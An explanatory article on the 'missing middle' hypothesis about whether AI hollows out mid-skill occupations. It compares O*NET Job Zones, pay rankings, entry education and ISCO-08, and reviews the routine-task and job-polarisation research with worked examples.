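# The "missing middle" hypothesis: does AI hollow out mid-skill occupations, or mainly affect the least and most prepared jobs?

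## What the missing middle hypothesis claims

The missing middle hypothesis concerns how artificial intelligence (AI) affects mid-skill jobs compared with jobs that need almost no preparation or many years of it. Writers who use the term disagree about what it claims. Some mean that AI will destroy mid-skill jobs. Others mean that AI mainly changes the simplest and the most demanding jobs, and leaves those in the middle largely unaffected.

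Researchers usually sort jobs by Job Zone, a five-step scale of how much preparation an occupation needs. A dishwasher (Zone 1) can learn the work in days. A security guard (Zone 2) may need up to a year of training on the job. An electrician (Zone 3) typically spends three or four years as an apprentice and often has to pass a licensing exam. According to O*NET OnLine's *Job Zones*, an accountant (Zone 4) needs four years of college and several years of work experience, and a surgeon (Zone 5) needs a college degree and five to seven years of specialised medical training. O*NET merged the two lowest steps in February 2026, but the research that gave rise to the hypothesis uses all five.

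Brookings' *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* draws on an Opportunity@Work analysis that identified "Gateway" occupations, which have strong links to both lower-paid and higher-paid work. People without a four-year degree move up through them. If AI reduced the number of these jobs, it would hurt the people who hold them and also those who have not reached them yet.

### Exposure, use and effect

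Research on automation treats an occupation, such as accountant, as a set of tasks, such as "prepare invoices". The standard inventory for the United States is O*NET, a Department of Labor database that describes about 1,000 occupations and contains nearly 20,000 task statements. Researchers study tasks because AI seldom affects every part of an occupation. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Handa, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic matched a million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, to O*NET tasks. They found AI use in a quarter of physical therapists' tasks, including research and patient education, but none in hands-on treatment.

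Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could speed up substantially. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* gives the example of teaching, which is less exposed than a fully remote job because AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom. Exposure does not measure who benefits. Faster grading might shorten teachers' workdays or let a school employ fewer teachers, and exposure would be the same in both cases.

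Use is what people have done with AI on those tasks, as logs record it or workers report it. It can differ considerably from exposure. Several clerical and office occupations rank low on use and high on exposure, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. The literature's terms blur this distinction. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) uses "observed exposure" for the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude, which is a measure of use, and "theoretical exposure" for exposure in the ordinary sense.

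Researchers also divide AI use into automation and augmentation. In automation, the person hands the task over with little involvement. Handa and colleagues give "Format this technical documentation in Markdown" as an example, and they also count sessions in which a user keeps pasting error messages back to the model until a program runs. In augmentation, the person stays involved, for example by revising a marketing strategy over several rounds, asking how neural networks work, or getting Claude to check a database query the person wrote. In Handa and colleagues' records from December 2024 and January 2025, 57% of conversations were augmentation. A year later the share was 52%, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026).

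The type of use depends on the product as well as the task. In the June 2026 data, the median chat that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a single human prompt. So a rise in automation-type use may mean only that people have moved to a different tool.

Lastly, an effect is a change in an occupation's employment or pay. Automation-type use describes only how someone used a chatbot, so linking it to lost work takes separate evidence. Handa and colleagues could not see whether a user pasted the output into a report, rewrote it or threw it away, or whether an employer then hired fewer people. Some definitions blur use and effect. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) defines automation as AI-induced changes that "directly replace human labor",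 and then lists Anthropic's two automation-type patterns under that heading.

### Where the phrase comes from

In their 2018 management book *Human + Machine*, Paul Daugherty and James Wilson of the consulting firm Accenture used "missing middle" to mean the work that people and machines do together, which lies between the work that each does alone. The term did not refer to mid-skill jobs. In *Start Imagining a Future of Human + Machine Today*, a short summary of the book, they call this middle missing because "no one talks about it or analyzes it" and because few companies were trying to fill it. Drawing on a survey of 1,090 companies and 450 case studies, they put fewer than 10% of companies at the stage where people and machines continually adapt to each other.

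Daugherty and Wilson's examples come from all over the preparation scale. At a global bank, software flags a suspicious transaction and a human expert judges whether to investigate. At Audi dealerships, a remote expert steers a robot around the garage and advises the mechanic under the hood. The startup Gigster uses AI to connect a software developer with others who face a similar problem. Mechanics and developers need very different amounts of schooling, but all these workers belong to the missing middle because they work with a machine. Daugherty and Wilson also wrote of a "growing number of jobs" there, so their phrase suggests expanding employment.

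Their later book, *Radically Human*, keeps this meaning, describing the missing middle as new ways of working that economic research on jobs largely leaves out. Accenture still uses the phrase in that sense to promote the updated edition of *Human + Machine*. A reviewer for UXmatters (2019) found the term unfortunately negative for a positive idea and doubted that it would last. The term has lasted, though partly by taking on other meanings.

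In May 2025, Mullens and Shen (2025) examined in *2ACT* whether the way people use AI on an occupation's tasks is related to that occupation's Job Zone. They say their findings "empirically validate the 'missing middle' hypothesis", which they credit to Daugherty and Wilson, but they do not define it consistently. In their abstract, it means that automation-type use goes with lower zones and augmentation-type use with higher ones. In their literature review, they support it with Handa and colleagues' finding that AI use peaks in mid-to-high-wage occupations and drops at both extremes. In their discussion, they tie it to the economist David Autor's argument that technologies which replace workers cluster in middle-skill jobs.

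Daugherty and Wilson's summary contains none of these ideas, and only the last has a gap in the middle. If automation gives way steadily to assistance as preparation rises, Zone 3 is an intermediate point in that trend. If use peaks among well-paid occupations and falls off at the extremes, the gaps are at the ends.

The drift in meaning is easy to understand, because "missing middle" also fits an older worry about job polarisation, the growth of low-paid and high-paid employment relative to the middle. Economists have studied polarisation for decades, and many describe the middle as "hollowing out". But the middle was never a single group of jobs. Brookings' *Job market polarization and U.S. worker skills* found a rapid decline in traditional middle jobs in construction, production and clerical work, and distinguished these from other middle-skill jobs that require more education after high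 school.

### Four claims under one name

At least four claims are called the "missing middle" hypothesis or are similar enough to it that readers confuse them. Each predicts a different curve across the five zones, and the shape of the curve is a convenient label for each claim.

The dip claim is that AI shrinks employment or pay in the middle, so it predicts that growth in jobs or wages sags around Zone 3. Many economists would test it by ranking jobs by pay instead of preparation. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, measures the middle as the share of employment in middle-wage occupations. It predicts that automating routine work will lower that share, while AI, which mostly affects cognitive tasks, need not. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) describes a different kind of hollowing, in which automation may take the medium-difficulty tasks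 within a single skill and leave people the simplest and the hardest. That could happen in every zone at once without a dip around Zone 3.

The U claim is that AI mainly affects the least and most prepared jobs, so an electrician's work changes less than a dishwasher's or a surgeon's. The claim can refer to exposure or to the size of the effect in either direction. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) offers the nearest thing to support. It places occupations between an "embodied" pole of physical work and a "linguistic" pole of work with language. Exposure to older automation fell mostly on lower-paid manual jobs, while language models bear most on the linguistic pole, where median earnings are about $80,000, against $34,000 at the embodied pole. Together, the two technologies might produce a U. Language models alone produce something closer to a rising line, since closeness to the linguistic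 pole has a rank correlation of 0.83 with Job Zone across 22 broad occupation groups (1 would mean identical orderings). Any support for the U claim therefore depends on counting older automation as AI.

The hump claim is that people use AI mostly in jobs that require upper-middle levels of preparation, and little in those that require the least or the most. Handa and colleagues found that representation in their data rises from Zone 1 to Zone 4, where most occupations call for a bachelor's degree, and falls in Zone 5. Waiters and anesthesiologists were both among the least represented, which they connect with the physical side of those jobs. The data cover tasks rather than workers, so some of the conversations counted as dietitians' work come from people who want advice about their own meals.

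The slope claim, stated in Mullens and Shen's abstract, is that AI automates less prepared jobs and assists more prepared ones. It predicts that the automation-type share of AI use falls from Zone 1 to Zone 5 while the augmentation-type share rises. It doesn't predict how much people use AI in each zone. If people had only ten AI conversations about dishwashing and handed the task over to AI in eight, dishwashing would look highly automated on this measure, though AI had barely affected it.

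| Claim | Quantity | Curve from Zone 1 to Zone 5 | What it implies for the electrician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dip | Effect: growth in employment or pay | Lowest around Zone 3 | Loses ground to both the dishwasher and the surgeon |
| U | Exposure, or size of effect | High at both ends, low in Zone 3 | Sees the least change |
| Hump | Use | Rises to Zone 4, lower in Zone 5 | Uses AI less than the accountant |
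| Slope | Type of use | Automation-type share falls, augmentation-type share rises | Hands over a smaller share of AI tasks than the security guard, a larger one than the accountant |

Some of these claims can be true together. Use could be highest in Zone 4 while its automated share falls from each zone to the next, which would fit both the hump claim and the slope claim. The dip and the U are harder to reconcile, because if exposure eliminates jobs and is greatest at the two ends, employment should shrink there rather than in the middle.

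A U-shaped curve with its low point at Zone 3 supports the dip claim if the vertical axis shows employment growth. If the axis shows exposure, the same curve counts against the claim, provided that exposure reduces employment.

### How use can peak without the middle shrinking

The hump claim is the easiest to mistake for evidence of a shrinking middle. As an invented example of what it implies for jobs, suppose people use AI for 4% of the work in Zone 1, 10% in Zone 2, 20% in Zone 3, 40% in Zone 4 and 16% in Zone 5, and that it halves the time those tasks take. The labour needed for the same output then falls by 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 8% respectively.

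If customers buy as much as before and employers cut every hour they save, employment falls by the percentage of hours saved. The largest losses are among accountants, who are in Zone 4. That trough is one zone too high to fit the dip claim, unless "the middle" includes jobs that need a degree.

Employment need not fall if the cheaper work attracts more customers. If demand for Zone 4 output grows by 25%, employment there is unchanged, because 1.25 times 0.8 is 1. Zone 3 needs growth of about 11% to break even. If demand grows enough in every zone, none loses jobs, and if it grows more than enough in Zone 4, employment peaks there, as use does. The same hump in use is therefore compatible with a trough, a flat line or a hump in employment.

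A study of 25,000 workers in Denmark found something like the flat line, with high AI use but no measurable change in wages or working hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. But the article also cites a Stanford study that found a 13% drop in employment among young workers in AI-exposed occupations, while employment among their experienced colleagues held steady. That difference is by age and could occur in any zone.

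Low recorded AI use in mid-skill jobs is also poor evidence that those jobs are safe. Handa and colleagues counted conversations by individual subscribers and free users but left out business customers, including every firm that connects its own software to the model. A company that connects a model to its billing system could cut clerical jobs without producing a conversation that such a study would count.

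## How occupations are ranked into low, middle and high

Whether the clerical jobs in that billing example belong to the middle depends on the ranking. O*NET puts billing clerks in Job Zone 3 and bank tellers in Job Zone 2, while economists who sort occupations by pay usually count both as middle. Researchers commonly rank occupations by O*NET's Job Zones, pay in a base year, the education a new entrant typically needs, or the skill levels of the international classification of occupations, ISCO-08.

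### How O*NET assigns a Job Zone

Job Zones grew out of an older measure called specific vocational preparation (SVP), which is the time a typical worker needs to learn a job well enough for average performance. Vocational schooling, apprenticeships, on-the-job training and relevant work experience all count towards it, according to SkillTRAN's *Frequency Counts*. The scale has nine levels, from a short demonstration (level 1) to more than ten years (level 9), and higher levels cover wider ranges of time. Level 4 covers three to six months, level 6 one to two years, and level 7 two to four years.

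The Labor Department's earlier catalogue, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, gave SVP ratings to more than 12,000 jobs. In 1998, O*NET's developers mapped those jobs onto 1,122 broader occupations, averaged the ratings within each occupation and sorted the averages into five zones (Rivkin and Craven, 2021, *Procedures for O\*NET Job Zone Assignment*).

Surveys have since replaced the old ratings. O*NET asks people who do a job, or experts on it, how much education, related experience and on-the-job training the work requires. Two work psychologists then each propose a zone. They give education the most weight, and group the twelve possible answers about it into five categories, one for each zone: less than high school (Zone 1), a high school diploma (Zone 2), anything between that and a bachelor's degree (Zone 3), a bachelor's degree (Zone 4) and anything beyond it (Zone 5).

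Experience and training can then move an occupation to a higher zone, most often when its education requirement is low. The analysts also compare the zone they chose with the occupation's previous zone, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' classification, similar occupations and the career ladder. In physical therapy, for example, the ladder runs from aides in Zone 2 to assistants in Zone 3 and physical therapists in Zone 5. A senior analyst settles disagreements.

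A Job Zone is an expert judgement that draws on survey answers. Even if the survey showed the same level of education for physical therapist aides and assistants, the ladder check would give analysts a reason to separate them. The steps between zones also differ in size, growing from months of preparation to years, but a study that fits a straight line through the five zones treats them as equal.

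| Job Zone | Usual education | SVP range and approximate time | Example jobs | Median annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sometimes a high school diploma | Below 4 (up to 3 months) | Waiter, dishwasher | $46,435 (Zones 1 and 2 together) |
| 2 | High school diploma | 4 to under 6 (3 months to 1 year) | Teller, upholsterer | $46,435 (Zones 1 and 2 together) |
| 3 | Vocational school, on-the-job experience or associate's degree | 6 to under 7 (1 to 2 years) | Barber, court reporter | $60,690 |
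| 4 | Bachelor's degree | 7 to under 8 (2 to 4 years) | Cost estimator, database administrator | $104,620 (database administrators only) |
| 5 | Graduate or professional degree | 8 and above (over 4 years) | Pharmacist, lawyer | $159,670 (lawyers only) |

The pay figures for Zones 1 to 3 come from Singulariki's *Job Zone 1-2* and *Job Zone Three*, which combine O*NET's zones with federal pay data for May 2024. Each figure is the pay of the median occupation in the zone. For Zones 4 and 5, the table gives the pay of single occupations, taken from Wagedex, a site that republishes federal pay data. Database administrators are in the best-paid 14% of all occupations, so their pay probably overstates typical Zone 4 pay.

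Electricians are hard to place on this scale. An apprenticeship of three or four years would be SVP level 7, which falls in Zone 4, but O*NET puts electricians in Zone 3. Based on formal education alone, they would be in Zone 2, because the usual educational requirement is a high school diploma.

Rivkin and Gregory (2025), in *O\*NET Job Zones in Transition*, attribute the merger of Zones 1 and 2 to automation and rising skill requirements, which had left few occupations in Zone 1. Ahluwalia Law Offices' *O\*NET Job Zone Update* (2026), which cites Labor Department research, puts the decline in Zone 1 at more than 70% over two decades. Studies that still use five zones therefore base their Zone 1 results on a small and shrinking set of occupations. This makes the left-hand end of any curve its least reliable part, and both the U claim and the hump claim depend on that end. The four-step scale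 also has no middle step, since Zone 3 is now the second of four.

### Pay, entry education and ISCO-08

Most research on job polarisation ranks occupations by their average pay in a base year, often 1980, and keeps that order for every later year.

Keeping the ranking fixed means that an occupation's decline is counted in the group where it started. Suppose typists earned middling pay in 1980, and computers then reduced both their numbers and their wages until they were among the worst-paid workers. If the researcher re-ranked occupations each year, typists would move into the low-paid group, and some of the decline would look like a loss at the bottom. Under the 1980 ranking, the decline counts as a loss in the middle. However, a fixed ranking becomes outdated. Web developers did not exist in 1980, so any place they have in that ranking is a guess.

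Many economists simplify further by ranking broad groups of occupations. Professional, managerial and technical work usually forms the top, and clerical, construction and production work the middle. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in their *Data Appendix* on processing US census data from 1980 to 2022, count healthcare support, protective services, food preparation and cleaning as low-skill. Such broad groups can combine jobs that need different levels of preparation. Protective services, for example, include security guards as well as detectives and firefighters, which O*NET puts in Zone 3.

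Individual occupations often rank differently by preparation than by pay, too. Power plant operators earn a median of $99,670 and flight attendants $67,130, according to Singulariki, and both are in Zone 1-2. Both earn more than the median Zone 3 occupation. Danger, shift work, union contracts and licences can all raise pay without lengthening the preparation a job needs.

An occupation's rank also depends on whether the researcher counts occupations or workers. Paralegals rank near the middle of occupations, with higher pay than 53% of the 825 that have published pay, according to Wagedex's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants Salary*. But in May 2024 they earned 23% more than the median US job, which paid $49,500 according to Bureau of Labor Statistics wage data. Low-paid occupations employ more people on average, so the median worker earns less than the median occupation pays.

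Ranking by entry education is simpler. The Bureau of Labor Statistics records the education that a new worker in each occupation typically needs, and researchers usually call a job middle-skill if it needs more than a high school diploma but less than a bachelor's degree. The bureau records on-the-job training separately, so a ranking based only on education puts electricians level with bank tellers, despite electricians' several years of apprenticeship.

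ISCO-08 is the International Labour Organization's classification of occupations, which many countries outside the United States use for their labour statistics. It has four skill levels, based on the nature of the work and on education and training. Level 1 is simple manual work, such as cleaning. Level 2 covers most clerical, sales, craft and machine-operating jobs. Level 3 is technical work that requires extensive factual and procedural knowledge, and level 4 is complex problem-solving based on theory. In its statistics, the organisation treats level 2 as medium-skilled and levels 3 and 4 as high-skilled. The medium group is very wide and includes both shop assistants and electricians.

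### Six jobs on four scales

In the table below, "middle" means Zone 3, an entry requirement between a high school diploma and a bachelor's degree, the middle pay group in polarisation research, or ISCO-08 level 2.

| Job | Job Zone | Typical entry education | Pay group and current median pay | ISCO-08 level | Middle on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | 2 | High school diploma | Middle, $39,340 | 2 | Pay group, ISCO-08 |
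| Customer service representative | 2 | High school diploma | Middle, $44,770 | 2 | Pay group, ISCO-08 |
| Electrician | 3 | High school diploma | Middle, $63,190 | 2 | Job Zone, pay group, ISCO-08 |
| Medical assistant | 3 | Certificate after high school | Low, $45,690 | 3 | Job Zone, education |
| Paralegal | 3 | Associate's degree | High, $62,890 | 3 | Job Zone, education |
| Database administrator | 4 | Bachelor's degree | High, $104,620 | 4 | None |

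The pay figures are for 2025, except the tellers' figure, which is for 2024. They come from O*NET OnLine and Wagedex, with the medical assistants' figure from O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 31-9092.00*. Which jobs are counted in an occupation can change its pay figure considerably. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Database Administrators and Architects* gives a 2024 median of $123,100 because it includes database architects along with administrators.

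None of the six jobs is in the middle on all four scales. The medical assistant is low on one, middle on two and high on the fourth. Tellers and customer service representatives are in the middle only on scales based on the kind of work they do or on what clerical work used to pay. Tellers now earn about a fifth less than the median US job.

Sorting by broad group also separates jobs that pay nearly the same. An electrician earns $300 a year more than a paralegal, but polarisation research usually puts the electrician in the middle group and the paralegal in the top one. It puts customer service representatives in the middle group and medical assistants in the bottom one, although medical assistants earn $920 a year more.

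The choice of ranking can decide whether a given set of job losses supports the dip claim. The United States had about 2.8 million customer service representatives and 347,000 tellers in 2024. If AI removed a fifth of these jobs, about 630,000, and changed nothing else, the middle would shrink in a ranking by pay group, as the dip claim predicts. In a ranking by Job Zone, the losses would fall in Zone 2, and Zone 3's share of all jobs would rise slightly. Both occupations are in fact expected to shrink between 2024 and 2034, according to official projections reported by O*NET OnLine.

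### Holzer's two middles

The economist Harry Holzer faced a version of this problem in his 2015 Brookings study, which separated two kinds of middle job. Economists were reporting that middle-skill jobs were disappearing, while employers complained that they could not fill their middle-skill vacancies. Holzer's calculations from Bureau of Labor Statistics data suggested that both were right, because they were talking about different jobs.

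The older middle consisted of construction, production and clerical jobs, which required fairly little education and were shrinking. The newer middle required longer training and was growing consistently. It included jobs in health care, mechanical maintenance and repair, and some services, and it had many of the unfilled vacancies. Holzer partly doubted the employers' complaints, since many of them had done little to raise wages or train people.

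Zone 3 contains parts of both the older and the newer middle, which is a problem for the missing middle hypothesis. In April 2025, O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Job Zone* listed payroll clerks and machinists from the older middle in Zone 3, along with respiratory therapists and aircraft mechanics from the newer one. It also listed janitors, web developers, air traffic controllers, embalmers and dancers.

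AI could affect these jobs very differently, because a language model can do much of a payroll clerk's paperwork but cannot do an electrician's physical work, such as pulling cable through a wall. Payroll clerks work mostly with records on a computer. In O*NET OnLine's survey data, 96% of electricians said they use their hands continually or almost continually, and 66% said they climb ladders, scaffolds or poles that often.

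Holzer separated jobs by education and growth, years before language models were in wide use, and had no reason to separate physical work from work with language. As a result, this division does not sort jobs by what AI can do, either. The older middle contains both payroll clerks and electricians. The newer one has respiratory therapists, who treat patients at the bedside, but health care also employs medical transcriptionists, who turn doctors' recordings into text.

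An average for Zone 3 may describe hardly any job in it. If AI could speed up 60% of the tasks in half of the zone's jobs and 4% in the other half, the average would be 32%. Zone 3 would then look moderately exposed on a chart, just as it would if AI could speed up 32% of the tasks in every job.

### What a ranking of occupations cannot show

All four scales rank jobs, and the people who do a job can differ greatly from what its rank suggests. For example, the typical entry requirement for paralegals is an associate's degree, but 189,010 working paralegals hold a bachelor's degree and only 80,262 hold an associate's, according to Data USA's *Paralegals & legal assistants*.

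Survey respondents disagree about how much education paralegals need. College Board's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* reports a government survey in which 46.5% said a bachelor's degree, 20% an associate's degree and 19% a high school diploma or less. On education alone, those answers suggest that the job belongs in Zone 4.

Pay varies just as widely. The worst-paid tenth of paralegals earn $44,740 or less, about the median for a customer service representative. The best-paid tenth earn at least $101,500, close to the median for a database administrator. If AI helped the best-paid paralegals and displaced the worst-paid ones, the occupation could stay in the same Job Zone and at about the same place in the pay ranking.

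Sharp cut-offs can also separate almost identical jobs. An average SVP of 6.9 falls in Zone 3's range, while 7.0 falls in Zone 4's. *Retooling the Definition of the Skilled Technical Workforce*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises a similar rule in another classification that uses O*NET data. Under that rule, an occupation counts as skilled technical work if its workers rate the technical knowledge they need at 4.5 on average, but not if they rate it at 4.4.

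O*NET also updates Job Zones slowly. Rivkin and Craven put the pace at about 100 occupations a year, so a full round of the 912 occupations with survey data takes about nine years. The pace varies, and O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports that the August 2026 release updated zone data for 168 occupations. Even so, some of the zones researchers use today probably rest on answers from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If AI has since made a job easier or harder to learn, the job's zone may not reflect that for years.

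When zones change, the revision can look like a change in the labour market. In 2026 O*NET moved computer systems analysts from Zone 3 to Zone 4 after re-evaluating its data, according to its *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. The law firm Greenspoon Marder, which advises employers on work visas, describes this as restoring the occupation to Zone 4, which implies that it had moved at least once before. Boilermakers, water treatment operators and programmers of computer-controlled machine tools moved down, from Zone 3 in April 2025 to Zone 1-2 by the middle of 2026. Counting Zone 3 jobs with the old list and then with the new one would show a decline even if no worker had lost a job. A sound comparison over time has to use one list throughout, just as research on pay keeps occupations in their base-year order.

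Job advertisements could reveal changes in an occupation's requirements within months. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, criticize O*NET for its small samples and infrequent updates. They built software that extracts O*NET's tasks and occupation codes, along with wages and skills, from more than 155 million online job ads, and they produced monthly figures for 2015 to 2025. But employers may ask for a degree that the work does not need. Ads also miss jobs that people fill by word of mouth, and they describe vacancies rather than the much larger number of jobs that people already hold.

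## How computers thinned out middle-wage jobs

For much of the period since 1980, middle-wage jobs have lost ground to higher- or lower-paid ones. The usual explanation is that computers took over routine tasks, which were most common in middle-wage clerical and production jobs, and that people who would once have held those jobs took better-paid or worse-paid ones instead. This explanation is the most fully developed argument for the dip claim and a large part of why many people expect AI to hollow out the middle. But it is based on ranking jobs by pay rather than preparation, and it concerns machines that work very differently from a language model.

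### Rules that a machine can follow

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) asked what computers do that changes the demand for workers. They compared the computer to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions punched on cards. Both machines carry out steps that someone has specified in advance for every contingency. Autor, Levy and Murnane therefore call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules.

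A task is routine if its steps can be written down as rules, whether or not it is dull or frequent. Checking the temperature of a steel finishing line counts as routine. Driving through city traffic did not in 2003, though millions of people did it every day, because nobody could write down the rules for it. Autor and his co-authors took this point from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell".

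| Type of task | Example | Usual pay of jobs that rely on it | Effect of computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Bookkeeping | Middle | Replace workers |
| Routine manual | Fitting windshields on an assembly line | Middle | Replace workers |
| Nonroutine cognitive | Managing staff, solving new problems | High | Make workers more productive |
| Nonroutine manual | Cleaning, driving in traffic | Low | Little direct effect |

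Their model has only two kinds of work, routine and nonroutine, and leaves out nonroutine manual work. Output is (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β, where R is routine labour, C is computing, N is nonroutine labour and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because R and C are added together, computers are a perfect substitute for routine workers, and routine pay falls in step with the price of computing. Nonroutine labour multiplies the result, so it becomes more valuable as routine input gets cheaper and more plentiful.

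Suppose β is 0.5 and the price of computing halves. Routine pay also halves. Firms use four times as much routine input for each unit of nonroutine labour, with all of the increase coming from computing, and nonroutine pay doubles. Someone who could have earned $20 an hour in routine work or $10 in nonroutine work can now earn $10 or $20, so they switch to nonroutine work and still earn $20. Someone who could have earned $20 in routine work or $4 in nonroutine work can now earn $10 or $8, so they stay in routine work at half their old pay.

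To test the idea, the economists matched job ratings from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles with census and survey data on American workers from 1960 to 1998. They converted each rating to a percentile rank, so that the average worker scored 50 on every kind of task in 1960. Between 1970 and 1998, the average score fell by 8.7 points for routine cognitive tasks and 4.3 for routine manual tasks. It rose by 6.8 points for analytical tasks and 11.5 for tasks that involve managing and dealing with people. Both routine scores had been rising in the 1960s and began to fall at about the time that businesses began to computerise.

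Industries that had relied more on routine work tended to use computers more. A routine share ten percentage points higher in 1960 went with on-the-job computer use about 13 points higher in 1997. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the routine share accounted for only a tenth of the variation between industries. The measures are also rough: routine manual work is measured by finger dexterity, which surgeons also need even though their work isn't routine.

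The main result of Autor and colleagues was that task changes could explain 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Rising demand for education would favour the top over everyone else, so this result alone does not explain why middle-wage jobs thinned out. That also requires routine tasks to be concentrated in middle-wage jobs, and lower-paid jobs to involve work that computers cannot do.

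### Why the middle loses to both ends

*The Polarization of the U.S. Labor Market* (Autor, Katz and Kearney, 2006) presents a model in which computers replace the routine tasks found in many traditional middle-wage jobs, complement the abstract tasks of high-wage jobs, and may do little directly to the manual tasks of low-wage jobs. Office cleaning, for example, doesn't require a degree, but it does require sight, dexterity and constant small adjustments. It pays badly because so many people can do it, which is also why a displaced typist can take it up.

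Daron Acemoglu and David Autor turned this into a formal model in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2011). The model places every task in the economy on a line from 0 to 1, in order of complexity. Low-skill, middle-skill and high-skill workers can all do any task, but the more skilled groups have a growing advantage as tasks get more complex. Employers give each task to whichever group does it most cheaply, so two thresholds divide the line. Low-skill workers do the tasks below the lower threshold, high-skill workers do those above the upper one, and middle-skill workers do those in between.

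In the simplest version of the model, buyers spend the same amount on every task. Each group's share of total income then equals its share of the line, and each worker's pay is the group's income divided by the number of workers in it.

In an invented economy, 100 workers earn a total of $2,000 an hour, and the thresholds are at 0.20 and 0.70. Machines take over the tasks from 0.35 to 0.55, and cheaper production raises total income to $2,500. If the 50 middle-skill workers kept to their old range of tasks, they would have only 30% of the line left and would earn $15 each, while low-skill workers would earn $20. The lower middle-skill wage leads employers to hire these workers for tasks just outside that range, so both thresholds move outwards. How far they move depends on how quickly each group's advantage fades along the line. In this example, they settle at 0.17 and 0.74.

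| Group | Workers | Tasks before | Hourly pay before | Tasks after | Hourly pay after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill | 25 | 0 to 0.20 | $16 | 0 to 0.17 | $17 |
| Middle-skill | 50 | 0.20 to 0.70 | $20 | 0.17 to 0.35 and 0.55 to 0.74 | $18.50 |
| High-skill | 25 | 0.70 to 1 | $24 | 0.74 to 1 | $26 |

About four of the 50 middle-skill workers now do tasks that low-skill workers used to do, and about five do tasks that high-skill workers used to do. If a statistician keeps the tasks in their original three groups, the number of workers in the low, middle and high groups changes from 25, 50 and 25 to roughly 29, 41 and 30. This dip in the middle appears even though no one is out of work and the typical middle-skill worker still does middle-skill tasks.

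The model's only definite prediction is that the middle group's pay falls relative to that of each of the other groups. Low-skill workers' pay could rise or fall. Automation raises total income, which helps them, but it also pushes displaced workers into competition with them. In the example, their pay rises by a dollar, but it would have fallen if total income had grown less.

### The evidence for a dip

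Autor, Katz and Kearney ranked American occupations by the education of their workers in 1980 and measured how each occupation's share of total hours changed afterwards. In the 1980s, growth rose almost steadily with education, and the lowest-skill occupations lost share. In the 1990s, high-skill jobs grew fastest, low-skill jobs grew modestly and middle-skill jobs grew slowest. The evidence that gave polarisation its name therefore shows middle-skill jobs growing slowest in only one of the two decades.

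In 2013, David Autor and David Dorn looked for a closer link between this pattern and computers by comparing 722 local labour markets in the United States. Places where more jobs had involved routine tasks adopted computers faster, and more of their less educated workers moved into low-paid service jobs such as food preparation, cleaning and security. These local differences are stronger evidence than a national trend, because a cause that affected the whole country equally could not produce them.

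Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons found in 2014 that the share of hours worked in middle-wage occupations fell by about nine percentage points in 16 European countries between 1993 and 2010. OECD's *What is happening to middle-skill workers?* applied their grouping to later data, mostly from Europe but including the United States. On average across countries, the middle group's share of employment fell from about 42% in the mid-1990s to 32% in 2016–2018, while the high group's rose from 35% to 43% and the low group's from 24% to 27%. The middle group consists of clerks, craft workers and machine operators. Shop assistants, whom the International Labour Organization counts as medium-skilled, are in the low group.

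The same analysis shows that the number of middle-wage jobs held roughly steady until the 2008 financial crisis, while other jobs grew in number. The middle-wage share could therefore shrink without any dismissals. If 42 of 100 jobs are middle-wage and the total grows to 131 while those 42 remain, their share falls to 32%. Between 2001 and 2007, employers hired for middle-skill jobs at the same annual rate as people left them, 15.8%. Departures clearly exceeded hiring only in the crisis years, at 18.2% against 14.4%.

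The share of workers in middle-skill jobs fell mostly because young people became less likely to enter them. Among people born before 1970, 32.8% worked in middle-skill occupations in their late twenties, compared with 26.5% of those born later. This is partly because more young people have degrees, but those without one also became less likely to start in the middle and more likely to start at the bottom. "Displaced" workers are therefore often young people who never got these jobs rather than clerks who lost them, so the decline could have been almost invisible in layoff data.

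### Holzer's objection to the premise

In a 2010 paper for the Center for American Progress, Autor described the US job market as sharply polarised. Harry Holzer replied in *Is the Middle of the U.S. Job Market Really Disappearing?* that he had seen no evidence that middle-skill jobs mostly involve routine tasks. He agreed that the middle had shrunk, and he and the economist Robert Lerman calculated that it fell from 55% of the workforce in 1986 to 48% in 2006. But he pointed out that production, transport and clerical jobs accounted for virtually all of the decline, while repair, sales and technician jobs held their share or grew.

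Holzer meant this as a criticism, and it does count against "hourglass" descriptions of the whole economy. But it supports the theory about tasks, because the jobs that declined were mostly routine, while nurses, technicians and repair workers have to handle unpredictable problems. This evidence suggests that computers reduced the number of routine middle-wage jobs, which made up a large enough share of the middle that the whole group shrank.

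### Whether the bottom grew

Hunt and Nunn (2019), in *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, made a more basic challenge. Most studies assign every worker in an occupation its average wage. Hunt and Nunn instead used each worker's own wage. They split the 1979 workforce into four equal groups by hourly wage, kept the boundaries fixed after adjusting for inflation, and counted the workers in each group every year until 2018. In 2018 dollars, the bottom group earned up to $11.71 an hour and the top group more than $25.25.

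Between 1979 and 2018, the top group grew from 25% of workers to 35%. The bottom group shrank from 25% to 18%, after peaking at 30% in the mid-1980s. The two middle groups together fell from 50% to 47%. Because the bottom shrank far more than the middle, the pattern is a general move upwards rather than a hollowing out of the middle.

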